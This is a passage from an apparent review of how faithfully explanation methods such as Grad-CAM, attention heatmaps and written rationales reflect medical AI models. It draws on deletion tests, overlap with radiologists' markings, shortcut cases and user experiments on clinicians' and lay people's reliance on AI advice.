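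The study compared seven heatmap methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only attention, and rollout merges the weights from successive layers. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

The researchers removed patches in four ways. They filled them with a black value or a white value, both far outside the range of the real scans, or with the lowest intensity found in the same scan. With attention masking, they instead left the image alone and blocked the chosen patches inside the network, so that no other patch could draw on them. These are the deletion areas for the methods that produce a separate map for each diagnosis:

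| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(The paper gives two figures for GMAR with attention masking, in different tables. Both are better than random.)

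With black patches, the heatmaps scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and the random order scored 0.355. A developer who ran only this version of the test would conclude that no method beats chance. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that the black patches probably looked so unlike real tissue that they disturbed the network wherever they appeared. With attention masking, the two best methods scored 0.336 and the random order scored 0.512, a difference far larger than the margin of error.

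Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the top two places in all four columns of Poolpol and colleagues' results, and were never more than 0.010 apart. Across these columns, the heatmaps' distance from chance changed much more than their order. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of the methods depends strongly on how patches are removed.

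The deletion and insertion results conflicted more seriously. Grad-SAM clearly beat the random order at deletion. At insertion, where higher is better, it scored 0.525 against 0.505 for the random order, with overlapping margins of error, while Grad-CAM scored 0.637. A vendor could make Grad-SAM look useful by reporting only deletion, or nearly worthless by reporting only insertion.

On the deletion test, where lower is better, the two methods based on attention alone scored 0.407 and 0.413, well behind Grad-CAM's 0.336. But attention produces one map per scan, whichever diagnosis the user asks about, while Grad-CAM produces a different map for each diagnosis. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three diagnoses. Grad-CAM's score then worsened to 0.475, behind both attention methods, and gradient attention rollout's worsened to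 0.409, about level with them. Attention therefore looks weak partly because its map is not specific to a diagnosis. The researchers acknowledge that the averaging is rough, and it also changed how the methods treat negative gradients, which may explain some of Grad-CAM's decline. In practice, a radiologist would still see the same attention map whether the diagnosis displayed beside it was "malignant" or "benign".

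### Attention heatmaps on tissue slides

Attention is the most common source of heatmaps in pathology, largely because the network already computes the weights. Slides suit removal tests better than MRI scans do, because a slide network accepts any number of patches and a researcher can leave some out without filling the gap with black or white. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, used this to run the largest comparison so far, extending xMIL, their earlier framework for explaining slide networks. They tested 60 settings, combining ten datasets, two ways of turning patches into numbers and three network designs, on tasks from tumour detection to predicting survival.

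In each setting they removed 1 percent of the patches at a time, once starting with the highest-scoring patches and once with the lowest. Their measure is the area for the lowest-first order minus the area for the highest-first order. If removing the lowest-scoring patches first in the earlier example gave confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.1, the area would be 0.7375 and the measure would be 0.7375 − 0.375 = 0.3625. The measure averages zero for a random ranking.

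Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues then ranked six explanation methods and a random baseline on every slide, so that 1 is the best possible rank and 7 the worst:

| Method | How it scores a patch | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Single | Runs the patch through the network as if it were the whole slide | 1.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Passes shares of the output back through the layers to the patches | 2.1 |
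| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from a reference input | 2.8 |
| Attention and two simple gradient methods | Attention weights, or gradients at the slide itself | 4.4 to 5.9 |

Attention was substantially less faithful than the top three methods in almost every setting, and in several it barely differed from the random baseline. The gap from the top three was smaller in classification tasks. Relevance propagation ranked first for transformers, and the single-patch method for the other two network designs.

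Attention loses some of these points because it doesn't show whether a patch raised or lowered the prediction. Removing the brightest patch first can therefore raise the probability of cancer, as on the slide with three patches in the previous section. The test treats bright areas as evidence for cancer, as people usually do when they read these maps, so it is fair for that use. It is less fair for finding which tissue the network weighted heavily in either direction. In the task of predicting a DNA-repair fault from breast cancer slides, attention highlighted much the same structures as the better methods but could not show which of them raised the prediction. In the task of predicting survival in kidney cancer, it highlighted considerably different tissue from those methods.

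When Chraki and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches from correctly classified cases, confidence fell steadily in CAR-MIL, their network with a second set of weights for contrary evidence, but not in the standard attention network. However, they ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the difference between its two sets of weights, which can be positive or negative, and the standard network's patches by attention, which is never negative. The steadier fall may therefore be due as much to the signed ranking as to the new way of training.

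Their tests on sets of handwritten digits support this reading. When the researchers ran each image alone through the standard network and ranked the images by its predictions instead of its attention, the score for finding supporting and contrary images rose from 53.1 to 87.7, close to CAR-MIL's 89.7. A laboratory could therefore get most of the improvement without replacing its model. The single-image method did worse, at 78.5 against CAR-MIL's 84.6, when the label depended on whether the set contained two consecutive digits, because testing one digit at a time cannot show the effect of a pair.

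Removing patches in steps of 1 percent is also coarse for tumour detection. On a slide with 10,000 patches, each step removes 100, and Vu, Vo and colleagues (*Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, 2025) point out that a few key patches can be enough to change the prediction abruptly. Their alternative starts with patches from healthy slides, swaps in patches from the tumour slide, highest score first, and records the prediction after one patch, after two, and so on up to 500. It works best on slides that contain a tumour, as they note, so it is less useful for checking the explanation of a negative result.

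### When explanation methods disagree

*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) compared versions of LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP on three networks that detect breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. It measured faithfulness by how much confidence fell, on average, as software masked the pixels each method ranked highest. SHAP scored highest at 0.61, ahead of Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM) at 0.57, and plain Grad-CAM scored lowest at 0.44. The Grad-CAM++ maps overlapped most with pathologists' markings, so the most faithful method was not the one that agreed best with experts.

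Costa da Silva also measured how much the maps overlapped with each other. The scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, where 1 means identical maps. If two maps each highlight 100 pixels, a score of 0.71 means that they share 71 of them. Costa da Silva takes the higher scores as a sign that the methods converge on what the network used, and proposes showing pathologists the areas that at least two methods highlight.

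Agreement between two methods does not show that either matches the model, because both can respond to strong outlines in the image, the fault that randomisation tests exposed. Costa da Silva's masking is also open to question. It replaced pixels with the image's average colour, and Innani and colleagues warn that blocks of solid colour on a slide create artefacts that do not look like tissue. In practice, speed may decide which method is used. SHAP took 14.2 seconds per image and Grad-CAM++ took 0.06, so on one processor a slide of 10,000 patches would take about 39 hours with SHAP and 10 minutes with Grad-CAM++.

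Researchers can also reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, depending on which prediction they use for comparison. Some software first cuts a slide down to a shortlist of patches and then picks a few of those to show the pathologist. To check the final selection, researchers can test whether the network's prediction from those few patches alone matches its prediction from the whole slide or from the shortlist. *CHARTER* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of drawing up a shortlist of 1,024 patches, judging the final 32 patches against each of these predictions. In 15 combinations of task and network, the better method changed with the comparison in 4 and stayed the same in 2, and the other 9 were too close to call.

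In two thirds of the clear cases, the better method depended on which prediction the researchers used as the standard. However, Jung and colleagues drew the 32 patches at random from the shortlist, whereas real software would choose them by some score. When they repeated one of the four reversed comparisons using the network's own ranking to choose patches, the reversal disappeared, although the choice of standard still affected the size of the gap between the methods. A buyer who reads that a handful of patches "preserves the model's prediction" should ask whether that means the prediction for the whole slide.

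### Written rationales and features inside the model

All these studies tested heatmaps, and their scores do not carry over to a paragraph written by a language model, but a tester can still alter part of the input and check whether the output changes. Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan and writes that the applicant's debts are too high. A tester can lower the debts in the file, leave everything else alone and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same however low the debts go, they were either one of several sufficient reasons or had no effect. The tester can then change something the rationale did not mention, such as the postcode. If that reverses the recommendation, the rationale omitted a factor that mattered.

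Researchers already have standard tests for explanations that consist of highlighted passages. As Jung and colleagues describe them, a comprehensiveness test removes the highlighted passages and measures how much the prediction changes, and a sufficiency test keeps only those passages and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Free-text explanations are harder to test. They do not rank every part of a patient's record, so testers cannot plot a curve from the ranking or compare it with a random order. Small changes of wording can also alter a language model's answer, so testers need control edits that should not affect it.

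The activation-patching study in the first section used reasoning questions rather than patient records or loan files, so its positive result may not apply to decisions in hospitals or banks.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to explain a model. It rewrites the model's internal signals as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and might call one "necrosis" because it responds to slides with dead tissue. Related methods in pathology start from concepts specialists already use. Innani and colleagues describe some that measure how sensitive an existing network is to a concept such as necrosis, and others that build the network to predict such concepts before it makes the diagnosis.

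A readable label can mislead in two ways. A feature labelled "necrosis" may respond to the dark staining that often accompanies necrosis, which a tester can check with darkly stained healthy tissue. Or the feature may detect necrosis correctly but have no effect on the diagnosis, which the tester can check by switching it off and running the model again. The autoencoder never reproduces the original signals perfectly, so the tester also has to measure how much the prediction changes when the reconstruction replaces them and every feature stays on. A hospital or lender that has not seen such results for its own model should treat the labels as guesses about how the model works.

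### A faithful map of a poor model

Even a faithful heatmap doesn't show how the network combines evidence from different regions. Two regions may affect the prediction only when both are present, or one may cancel the other's effect. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a slide network's behaviour follows human-readable decision rules.

A removal test also cannot distinguish sound evidence from a shortcut. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues examined a network that predicts from tissue slides whether a head and neck cancer carries the human papillomavirus (HPV). They counted the types of cell in the 10% of patches with the highest relevance scores. In one group of slides, these patches contained many immune cells inside the tumour, a known sign of the virus. In another group, many of the immune cells lay outside the tumour, and every slide came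 from the tonsil. HPV tumours often grow there, so the network may have learned to recognise the site rather than the infection. In five other HPV-positive slides, a pathologist found none of the virus's typical signs. The network may have relied on an unknown sign of infection in these slides or on an accidental pattern in the data. Settling these questions would take other evidence, such as how well the network performs on tonsil tumours without the virus.

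The breast MRI network detected 53 percent of the malignant cases in its test set. For a cancer it missed, a perfectly faithful heatmap would show which tissue led the network to the wrong answer. A developer could use that to improve the next version, but the cancer would still go undetected unless the radiologist found it independently.

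## Comparison with known answers

Researchers in medicine can check whether a heatmap highlights the same area of a scan that a radiologist outlined as a tumour, although a heatmap that matches the outline may still not show what the model relied on. The reason for a refused loan can't be outlined in this way. In lending and public services, the records also often lack the outcome a model predicts or contain only a proxy for it.

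### Scoring a map against an expert's marking

The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map $A$ and the marking $B$ share, divided by the area that either of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose the software highlights 100 pixels, an expert marks 80 as lesion, and 40 pixels are in both. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 pixels, so the score is 40/140, or about 0.29. A heatmap has shades, so the researcher has to choose how bright a pixel must be to count as highlighted. A lower cut-off might enlarge the highlighted area to 300 pixels and include all 80 that the expert marked, but the score would fall to 80/300, or about 0.27.

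The hit rate is more lenient because it counts only how often the map's brightest pixel falls inside the marking. Large findings are easier to hit. If a marking covers 30 percent of the image, a pixel chosen at random will land inside it 30 percent of the time.

Once experts have marked a set of images, anyone can score a new method on it without asking a clinician again. This convenience may be one reason so few clinicians take part in evaluations. For their review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) excluded 90 articles after reading them in full, because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

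Heatmaps can look convincing even when they overlap little with experts' markings. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* presents Grad-CAM maps of lung and breast cancer as "compelling evidence" that the network has learned real signs of disease, but the maps' mean IoU with the experts' markings was 0.08. If a map and a marking are the same size, an IoU of 0.08 means that about 15 percent of each overlaps the other.

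### Chest X-rays

Most recent tests use CheXlocalize, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford on which radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. In 2022, its developers compared seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others independently marked the same images to provide a human score. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but its IoU was on average 24 percent lower than these three radiologists' and its hit rate 29 percent lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, and the heatmaps generally did worse on small or irregularly shaped findings.

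Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists' on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, probably because radiologists disagree so much about its borders. The test conditions also favored both Grad-CAM and the radiologists, because the researchers calculated IoU only where the network had correctly found the disease, and the comparison radiologists knew the diagnosis before they marked the diseased area.

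Newer networks have not closed the gap. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, tested a network designed to be easier to explain. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a transformer at one US hospital and tested them there and at hospitals elsewhere. These are the hit rates on CheXlocalize:

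| Test | Map | Hit rate | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wienholt and colleagues | Grad-CAM | 0.376 | 0.814 |
| Wienholt and colleagues | MedicalPatchNet | 0.485 | 0.814 |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Grad-CAM, convolutional network | 0.575 | 0.888 |
| Chapagai and colleagues | Grad-CAM, transformer | 0.381 | 0.888 |

The two tests are not directly comparable, because Wienholt and colleagues weighted ten kinds of finding equally, while Chapagai and colleagues pooled 520 individual findings. Averages also hide large differences between diseases. The convolutional network's map hit the marking for 96 percent of enlarged hearts at the training hospital, but only 5 percent of cases of thickened pleura (the lining around the lungs) at two hospitals in Hanoi.

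The choice of cases can reverse a ranking. When Wienholt and colleagues scored only correct diagnoses, Grad-CAM++ had an IoU of 0.238 and their method reached at most 0.168. When they included false alarms and missed findings, their method scored 0.069 and Grad-CAM++ 0.054. A hospital would want the wider count, since a doctor looking at a heatmap doesn't yet know whether the diagnosis is correct.

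Vision-language models, which link images to text, show a similar pattern. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them on 12,601 cases and 36 kinds of finding. The best, CARZero, hit the marking in 84 percent of pneumonia cases but in fewer than 6 percent of cases of pneumothorax, which is air outside the lung that may appear only as a thin strip. Models trained on chest X-rays did much better than CLIP, a general-purpose model. The benchmark's IoU figures are somewhat inflated because the software tried cut-offs from 0 to 1 and kept the best, which is possible only when the answers are already known.

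Another kind of vision-language model answers a doctor's questions in words. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, found that no heatmap from such a model had more than 22 percent of its weight inside the radiologists' outlines. This figure alone is limited evidence against the models, because one of the two ordinary X-ray classifiers used as a positive control reached only 21 percent. A test on a second dataset gives stronger evidence. Attention from MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, covered the radiologists' boxes less well (0.037) than boxes that the researchers had shifted or placed at random (0.042 to 0.052).

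Developers can raise overlap by training a model on where experts look. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) describes a model trained on records of radiologists' gaze. The model located findings with an IoU 42 percent higher on average than other foundation models and similar models. But a model can learn to point where a radiologist would look without using that region for its diagnosis.

### Well-placed maps beside wrong diagnoses

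A doctor might still hope that a badly placed heatmap will give away a wrong diagnosis. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per network. A hospital using the software has no expert markings to compare with, so they measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map's weight inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

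If the chest covers half the image and holds 80 percent of the map's weight, $E$ is 1.6. If the map is spread evenly over the image, $E$ is 1.

Between 47 and 66 percent of the networks' positive findings were false alarms, depending on the network and hospital, so a reliable warning would have been useful. The researchers scored each warning sign by how well it separated true findings from false alarms, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. At the training hospital, $E$ scored 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, while the networks' own confidence scored 0.646 and 0.660, respectively. A false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the map looks anatomically sensible whether the finding is true or false.

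In Hanoi, $E$ became informative for the convolutional network, at 0.618, but confidence still did better, at 0.685. An error detector that Chapagai and colleagues had calibrated at the training hospital nevertheless performed worse in Hanoi with $E$ than without it, because it had learned that findings with well-placed maps were slightly more often wrong, and in Hanoi they were more often right. Keeping only the more confident half of the Hanoi findings cut the share of false alarms from 57 to 42 percent, while keeping the half with the best-placed maps cut it to 50 percent.

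$E$ is a crude measure, because a map can lie entirely within the chest and still miss the lesion. A finer measure might work better, but it would require the lesion's location, which the software is meant to find.

### Why overlap is not faithfulness

Wienholt and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which every X-ray with a fracture carries the letter "R", every X-ray without one carries "L", and a network learns to classify the images by the letter. One explanation method correctly highlights the letter, so it never overlaps with a fracture. Another highlights bones at random and gets a higher overlap score because it sometimes hits a fracture by chance.

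The MedicalPatchNet network cuts an X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the scores, so its map shows exactly how much each square contributed. It classified the ten CheXlocalize findings about as well as a standard network of the same type, with scores of 0.907 and 0.908 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Yet more than half the time, the brightest point of its map fell outside the area radiologists had marked. For enlarged hearts, it fell inside that area in 27 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent for radiologists. Radiologists mark the whole heart, but a network may need only the edges to judge its size.

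High overlap can also be misleading. Sadanandan and Behzadan hid small squares of each image in turn to see which affected a model's answer. For Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, about 20 percent of the attention fell inside the radiologists' boxes, but those areas accounted for only 3 percent of the effect on the answers. For MedGemma, the boxes contained 9 percent of the attention but accounted for 15 percent of the effect, so its heatmap understated how much the model used the relevant tissue. Poolpol and colleagues note that a heatmap can overlap a lesion merely because of the structure of the image.

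### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a particular dataset without being a sign of the disease. In one X-ray that Wienholt and colleagues show, the network wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax, and all four heatmaps highlighted a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to drain a pneumothorax, so the tube and the diagnosis often appear together in the training data.

*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports the same fault in networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Early in the pandemic, developers had often taken positive images from one source and negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. The networks did almost perfectly on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from elsewhere. Heatmaps helped to show why by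 highlighting the image borders and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second network to make negative images resemble positive ones and vice versa, and it altered the same kinds of detail.

The drop in accuracy on outside images proved that something was wrong, and the heatmaps helped identify it. Heatmaps can identify a shortcut only if it occupies a particular place in the image. If one hospital's scanner gives every image a slightly different contrast, the effect is spread over the whole image, and Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that even their map can't isolate it.

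A heatmap can also highlight the right region when the network does not use the features that matter there. Pathologists distinguish two types of breast cancer partly by whether the cells form ducts or single-file strands. Li and Su (2026), in *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning*, kept every patch of tissue from breast cancer slides but shuffled the patches' recorded positions. Several networks, including some with components designed to use position, classified the slides almost as accurately as before. They apparently relied on how much of each tissue type was present, which a heatmap over the tumour would not have revealed.

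### The asthma patients

An interpretable model can expose the same kind of fault in tabular patient data. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than otherwise similar patients. The records did show this pattern, because the hospitals had tended to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. If a hospital had used the score to choose whom to send home, it would have withheld that care from them.

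Researchers had found the problem in the same data in the 1990s, when a simple rule-based model produced the asthma rule. They decided against a more accurate neural network, which might have learned the same rule without anyone being able to see it. The 2015 model adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a doctor can find the asthma term and correct it.

Testing on held-out patients would not have caught the fault, because those patients had received the same intensive care. An attribution tool applied to the neural network might have shown that asthma lowered the score, but without the certainty of reading the formula. Either way, someone had to know enough medicine to see that the result made no sense. Reviewers could easily miss a similar error about a less familiar condition.

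### Applicants who never get to repay

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default, a rate of 5 percent. The overall rate depends on what the other 400 would have done, which the lender never finds out:

| Default rate if the 400 had received loans | Their defaults | All defaults | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 48 | 78 | 7.8% |
| 30% | 120 | 150 | 15% |

The lender's records are identical in both cases, so it can't tell whether it turned away 352 people who would have repaid or 280. If it tests a new model on the 600 loans it made, the results apply to people like those it already approves, and the model may do much worse on the applicants it would newly accept.

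Selection can also distort the reasons a model learns, much as intensive care did for asthma. For example, loan officers might approve applicants with a past bankruptcy only when something unrecorded reassures them, such as a conversation about a new job. These borrowers would then repay unusually well, and a model trained on the lender's data might treat bankruptcy as harmless. A faithful explanation would show that it does. Lenders can buy credit-bureau records of how refused applicants handled loans from other firms, but those borrowers had to pass another lender's selection and may have had different terms.

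The true reason for a refusal is also missing. An old file may record the reason an officer ticked, but that may not be what decided the case. For an automated refusal, the true reason is whatever the formula responded to. Credit experts can't identify it by judging which listed factors seem sensible, because that measures plausibility, and only tests on the model itself can measure faithfulness.

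### Outcomes that stand in for something else

Public agencies and health programmes often have complete records of an outcome other than the one they want to predict. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that selected patients for a programme of extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted medical costs instead. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care. At the score at which patients were automatically put forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that correcting this difference would raise the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

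The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed little wrong. A faithful explanation might have listed earlier bills and hospital visits, which are sensible reasons to expect high costs. The researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with the patients' illnesses. Recorded illnesses are also an imperfect measure of need, since people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses.

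Child-protection scores have a further problem when removal from home is used as the measure of harm, because an agency removes children mostly from families it has investigated. Suppose that in each of two districts, 100 families are reported and children are at serious risk in 10 of them. The agency investigates 80 families in the first district and 20 in the second, chosen at random, and removes the children wherever it finds serious risk. On average, it will remove children from 8 families in the first district and 2 in the second. A model trained on these removals will rate the first district as four times as dangerous. If the agency then uses the scores to decide whom to investigate, the next round of data will seem to confirm the difference.

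Benefit fraud data has the same problem, since an agency records fraud only where investigators look. In both cases the model's explanation could correctly list the district as a reason for the score, but a caseworker could mistake that for a fact about the family. Hospital injury records are a better check on a child-protection score because the agency doesn't create them, but they miss neglect that leaves no injury.

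### Making the answer known

When researchers don't know which features a model relies on, they can add one themselves. They might put a small mark on most of the X-rays labelled "pneumonia", train a network on them, and then delete the mark to confirm that the predictions change. If the predictions do change, the heatmap's overlap with the mark is a fair test of faithfulness. The handwritten-digit sets that Chraki and colleagues used work on a similar principle. But a sharp mark in one corner is about the easiest feature for a heatmap to highlight, so a method that passes this test could still fail on a faint pattern spread across both lungs.

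Fully synthetic data give more control. Li and Su built one task in which the label depended only on the mix of tissue types and another in which it depended only on their arrangement. Strong slide networks solved the first task and failed the second. This is much clearer evidence than a small change in accuracy on real slides, which contain both kinds of information. A researcher could also generate loan applications from a known formula and check whether SHAP recovers it, but the result would depend on how realistic the applications were. If income and debt varied independently in the synthetic data, the test would miss the problems that correlated features cause for SHAP in real credit files.

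Random audits recover missing outcomes rather than missing reasons. The lender in the example could approve 40 of the 400 refused applicants at random. It should expect about 5 defaults if the true default rate is 12 percent and 12 if it is 30 percent. Chance alone would typically shift either count by two or three, so 8 defaults would not settle which rate is right, and the lender would have to make more loans that it expects to lose money on. An agency can also investigate a random sample of the reports it would otherwise have closed, but the families in that sample would face an intrusive inquiry that nothing in their own case called for.

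## Experiments with clinicians and the public

In most of the recent experiments, advice from an AI has made clinicians and lay people more accurate on average. Adding an explanation has had smaller effects that vary between experiments. In one experiment, written rationales led lay people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, while radiologists in another did best when they could read step-by-step reasoning.

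### Isolating the effect of an explanation

Researchers who want to know what an explanation adds have to compare three conditions: no advice, advice alone, and advice with the explanation. If they leave out advice alone, they can't tell whether people improved because of the explanation or because a fairly accurate model told them the answer. They also have to report right and wrong advice separately, because two displays with the same average can carry different risks. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100:

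| Display | Correct decisions in the 80 cases where the AI is right | Correct decisions in the 20 cases where it is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 6 | 74 |
| B | 64 | 10 | 74 |

Doctors using display A follow the AI more closely than those using display B. If doctors behaved the same way at a hospital with different patients, where the AI is right in only 60 of 100 cases, they would make 63 correct decisions with A and 68 with B.

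*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), published in the medical journal *JAMA*, reports a trial with 457 US hospital clinicians. They read short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For some patients they saw predictions from an ordinary model, and for others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that rated pneumonia likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw heatmaps over the chest X-rays.

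Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about two points between the two biased-model results could easily be chance, so the trial gives little evidence that explanations let clinicians catch a biased model.

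### Lay people and a persuasive rationale

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two online experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a different title. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was a melanoma or harmless. For every participant, the model's advice was right on ten photographs and wrong on two. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed only the model's prediction and confidence, and the other three also showed either a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same label, or a written rationale.

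Average accuracy rose from 69.7 to 75.8 percent with the AI. These are the changes for each display, in percentage points:

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each display that increased the gain also increased the loss, and the loss stayed between 1.6 and 1.7 times the gain. This would be expected if the explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often. An explanation that helped people tell good advice from bad would increase the gain and reduce the loss. The losses are larger than the gains partly because people were initially right about 70 percent of the time, so they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

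GPT-4V, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2023, wrote the rationales. It had to justify predictions that a separate image network had already made, whether or not they were correct, so the rationales did not describe the network's own computation. In one case, the network misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole did not match, which is a recognised warning sign of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the rationales seldom cited a feature that was absent, but often cited one that was only partly present or hard to see.

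Three dermatologists also scored the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, lay people given low-scoring rationales still did 11.7 points better than those given low-scoring heatmaps and 9.2 points better than those given low-scoring similar images. They apparently responded more to being given a reason than to how good it was. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article about the experiments, Zewe (2026) adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

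### The break-even point

Whether a written rationale is better than a bare prediction for lay people depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share $p$, and suppose that the effects in the table stay constant. The rationale gives the higher average accuracy when

$$13.4p-21.1(1-p) > 8.6p-14.6(1-p)$$

This simplifies to $4.8p > 6.5(1-p)$, so $p$ must exceed 6.5/11.3, or about 58 percent. The AI in the experiment was right 83 percent of the time, well above this threshold.

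When the AI is only 58 percent accurate, though, both displays lower people's accuracy by a little over one percentage point compared with no advice. The bare prediction starts to help when the AI is about 63 percent accurate, and the rationale starts to help at about 61 percent. Judged only by average accuracy, then, any AI accurate enough to advise lay people would help them more if it included the rationale.

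Average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a needless visit to the doctor as equal mistakes. If each decision made worse by wrong advice counted three times as much as one improved by right advice, showing the AI's rationale would be better than showing the prediction alone only if the AI were right more than about 80 percent of the time, a threshold the AI in the experiment barely exceeded. Most of the benefit also came from harmless moles, which participants classified 11 percentage points more accurately with the AI.

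The effects would probably vary. Someone who learned that the AI was wrong on five of the 12 photographs would trust it less, whatever the display. A newer language model might write more careful rationales than GPT-4V did, or more persuasive ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. The extra harm from rationales was barely statistically significant (p = 0.035), so 58 percent is a rough estimate.

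### How far expertise protects

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, with AI advice that was right about 79 percent of the time. Their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5 percent of cases without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with it. They gained most when the AI showed only its prediction (25.8 points) and least when it gave a written rationale (17.7 points).

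The 8.1-point difference was not statistically significant. Its margin of error runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for the rationale to a 4.4-point advantage, so it is too early to conclude that physicians do better without explanations. The safer conclusion is that physicians did not get the large benefit that lay people got from rationales when the AI was right.

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), a statement from Xu's department at Columbia University (DBMI), Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat the explanation itself as evidence.

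That is plausible, but the low starting point is a simpler explanation. Physicians who are right 11.5 percent of the time have few correct diagnoses that wrong advice could change. They could have replaced every wrong diagnosis of their own with the AI's wrong diagnosis, and their accuracy would have stayed the same.

Because the experiments differed in difficulty, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted people as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found more of them among the students. On a task this hard, the measure can also count people who ignore the AI as deferential. Each participant typically got wrong advice on two or three photographs. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 percent of the time would have a 69 to 78 percent chance of getting all of those photographs wrong.

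The same weakness affects the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with (65.8 percent among lay people, compared with 72.5 percent for the rest). Less accurate people are more likely to misjudge both photographs that came with wrong advice, even if they don't follow the AI more than others do.

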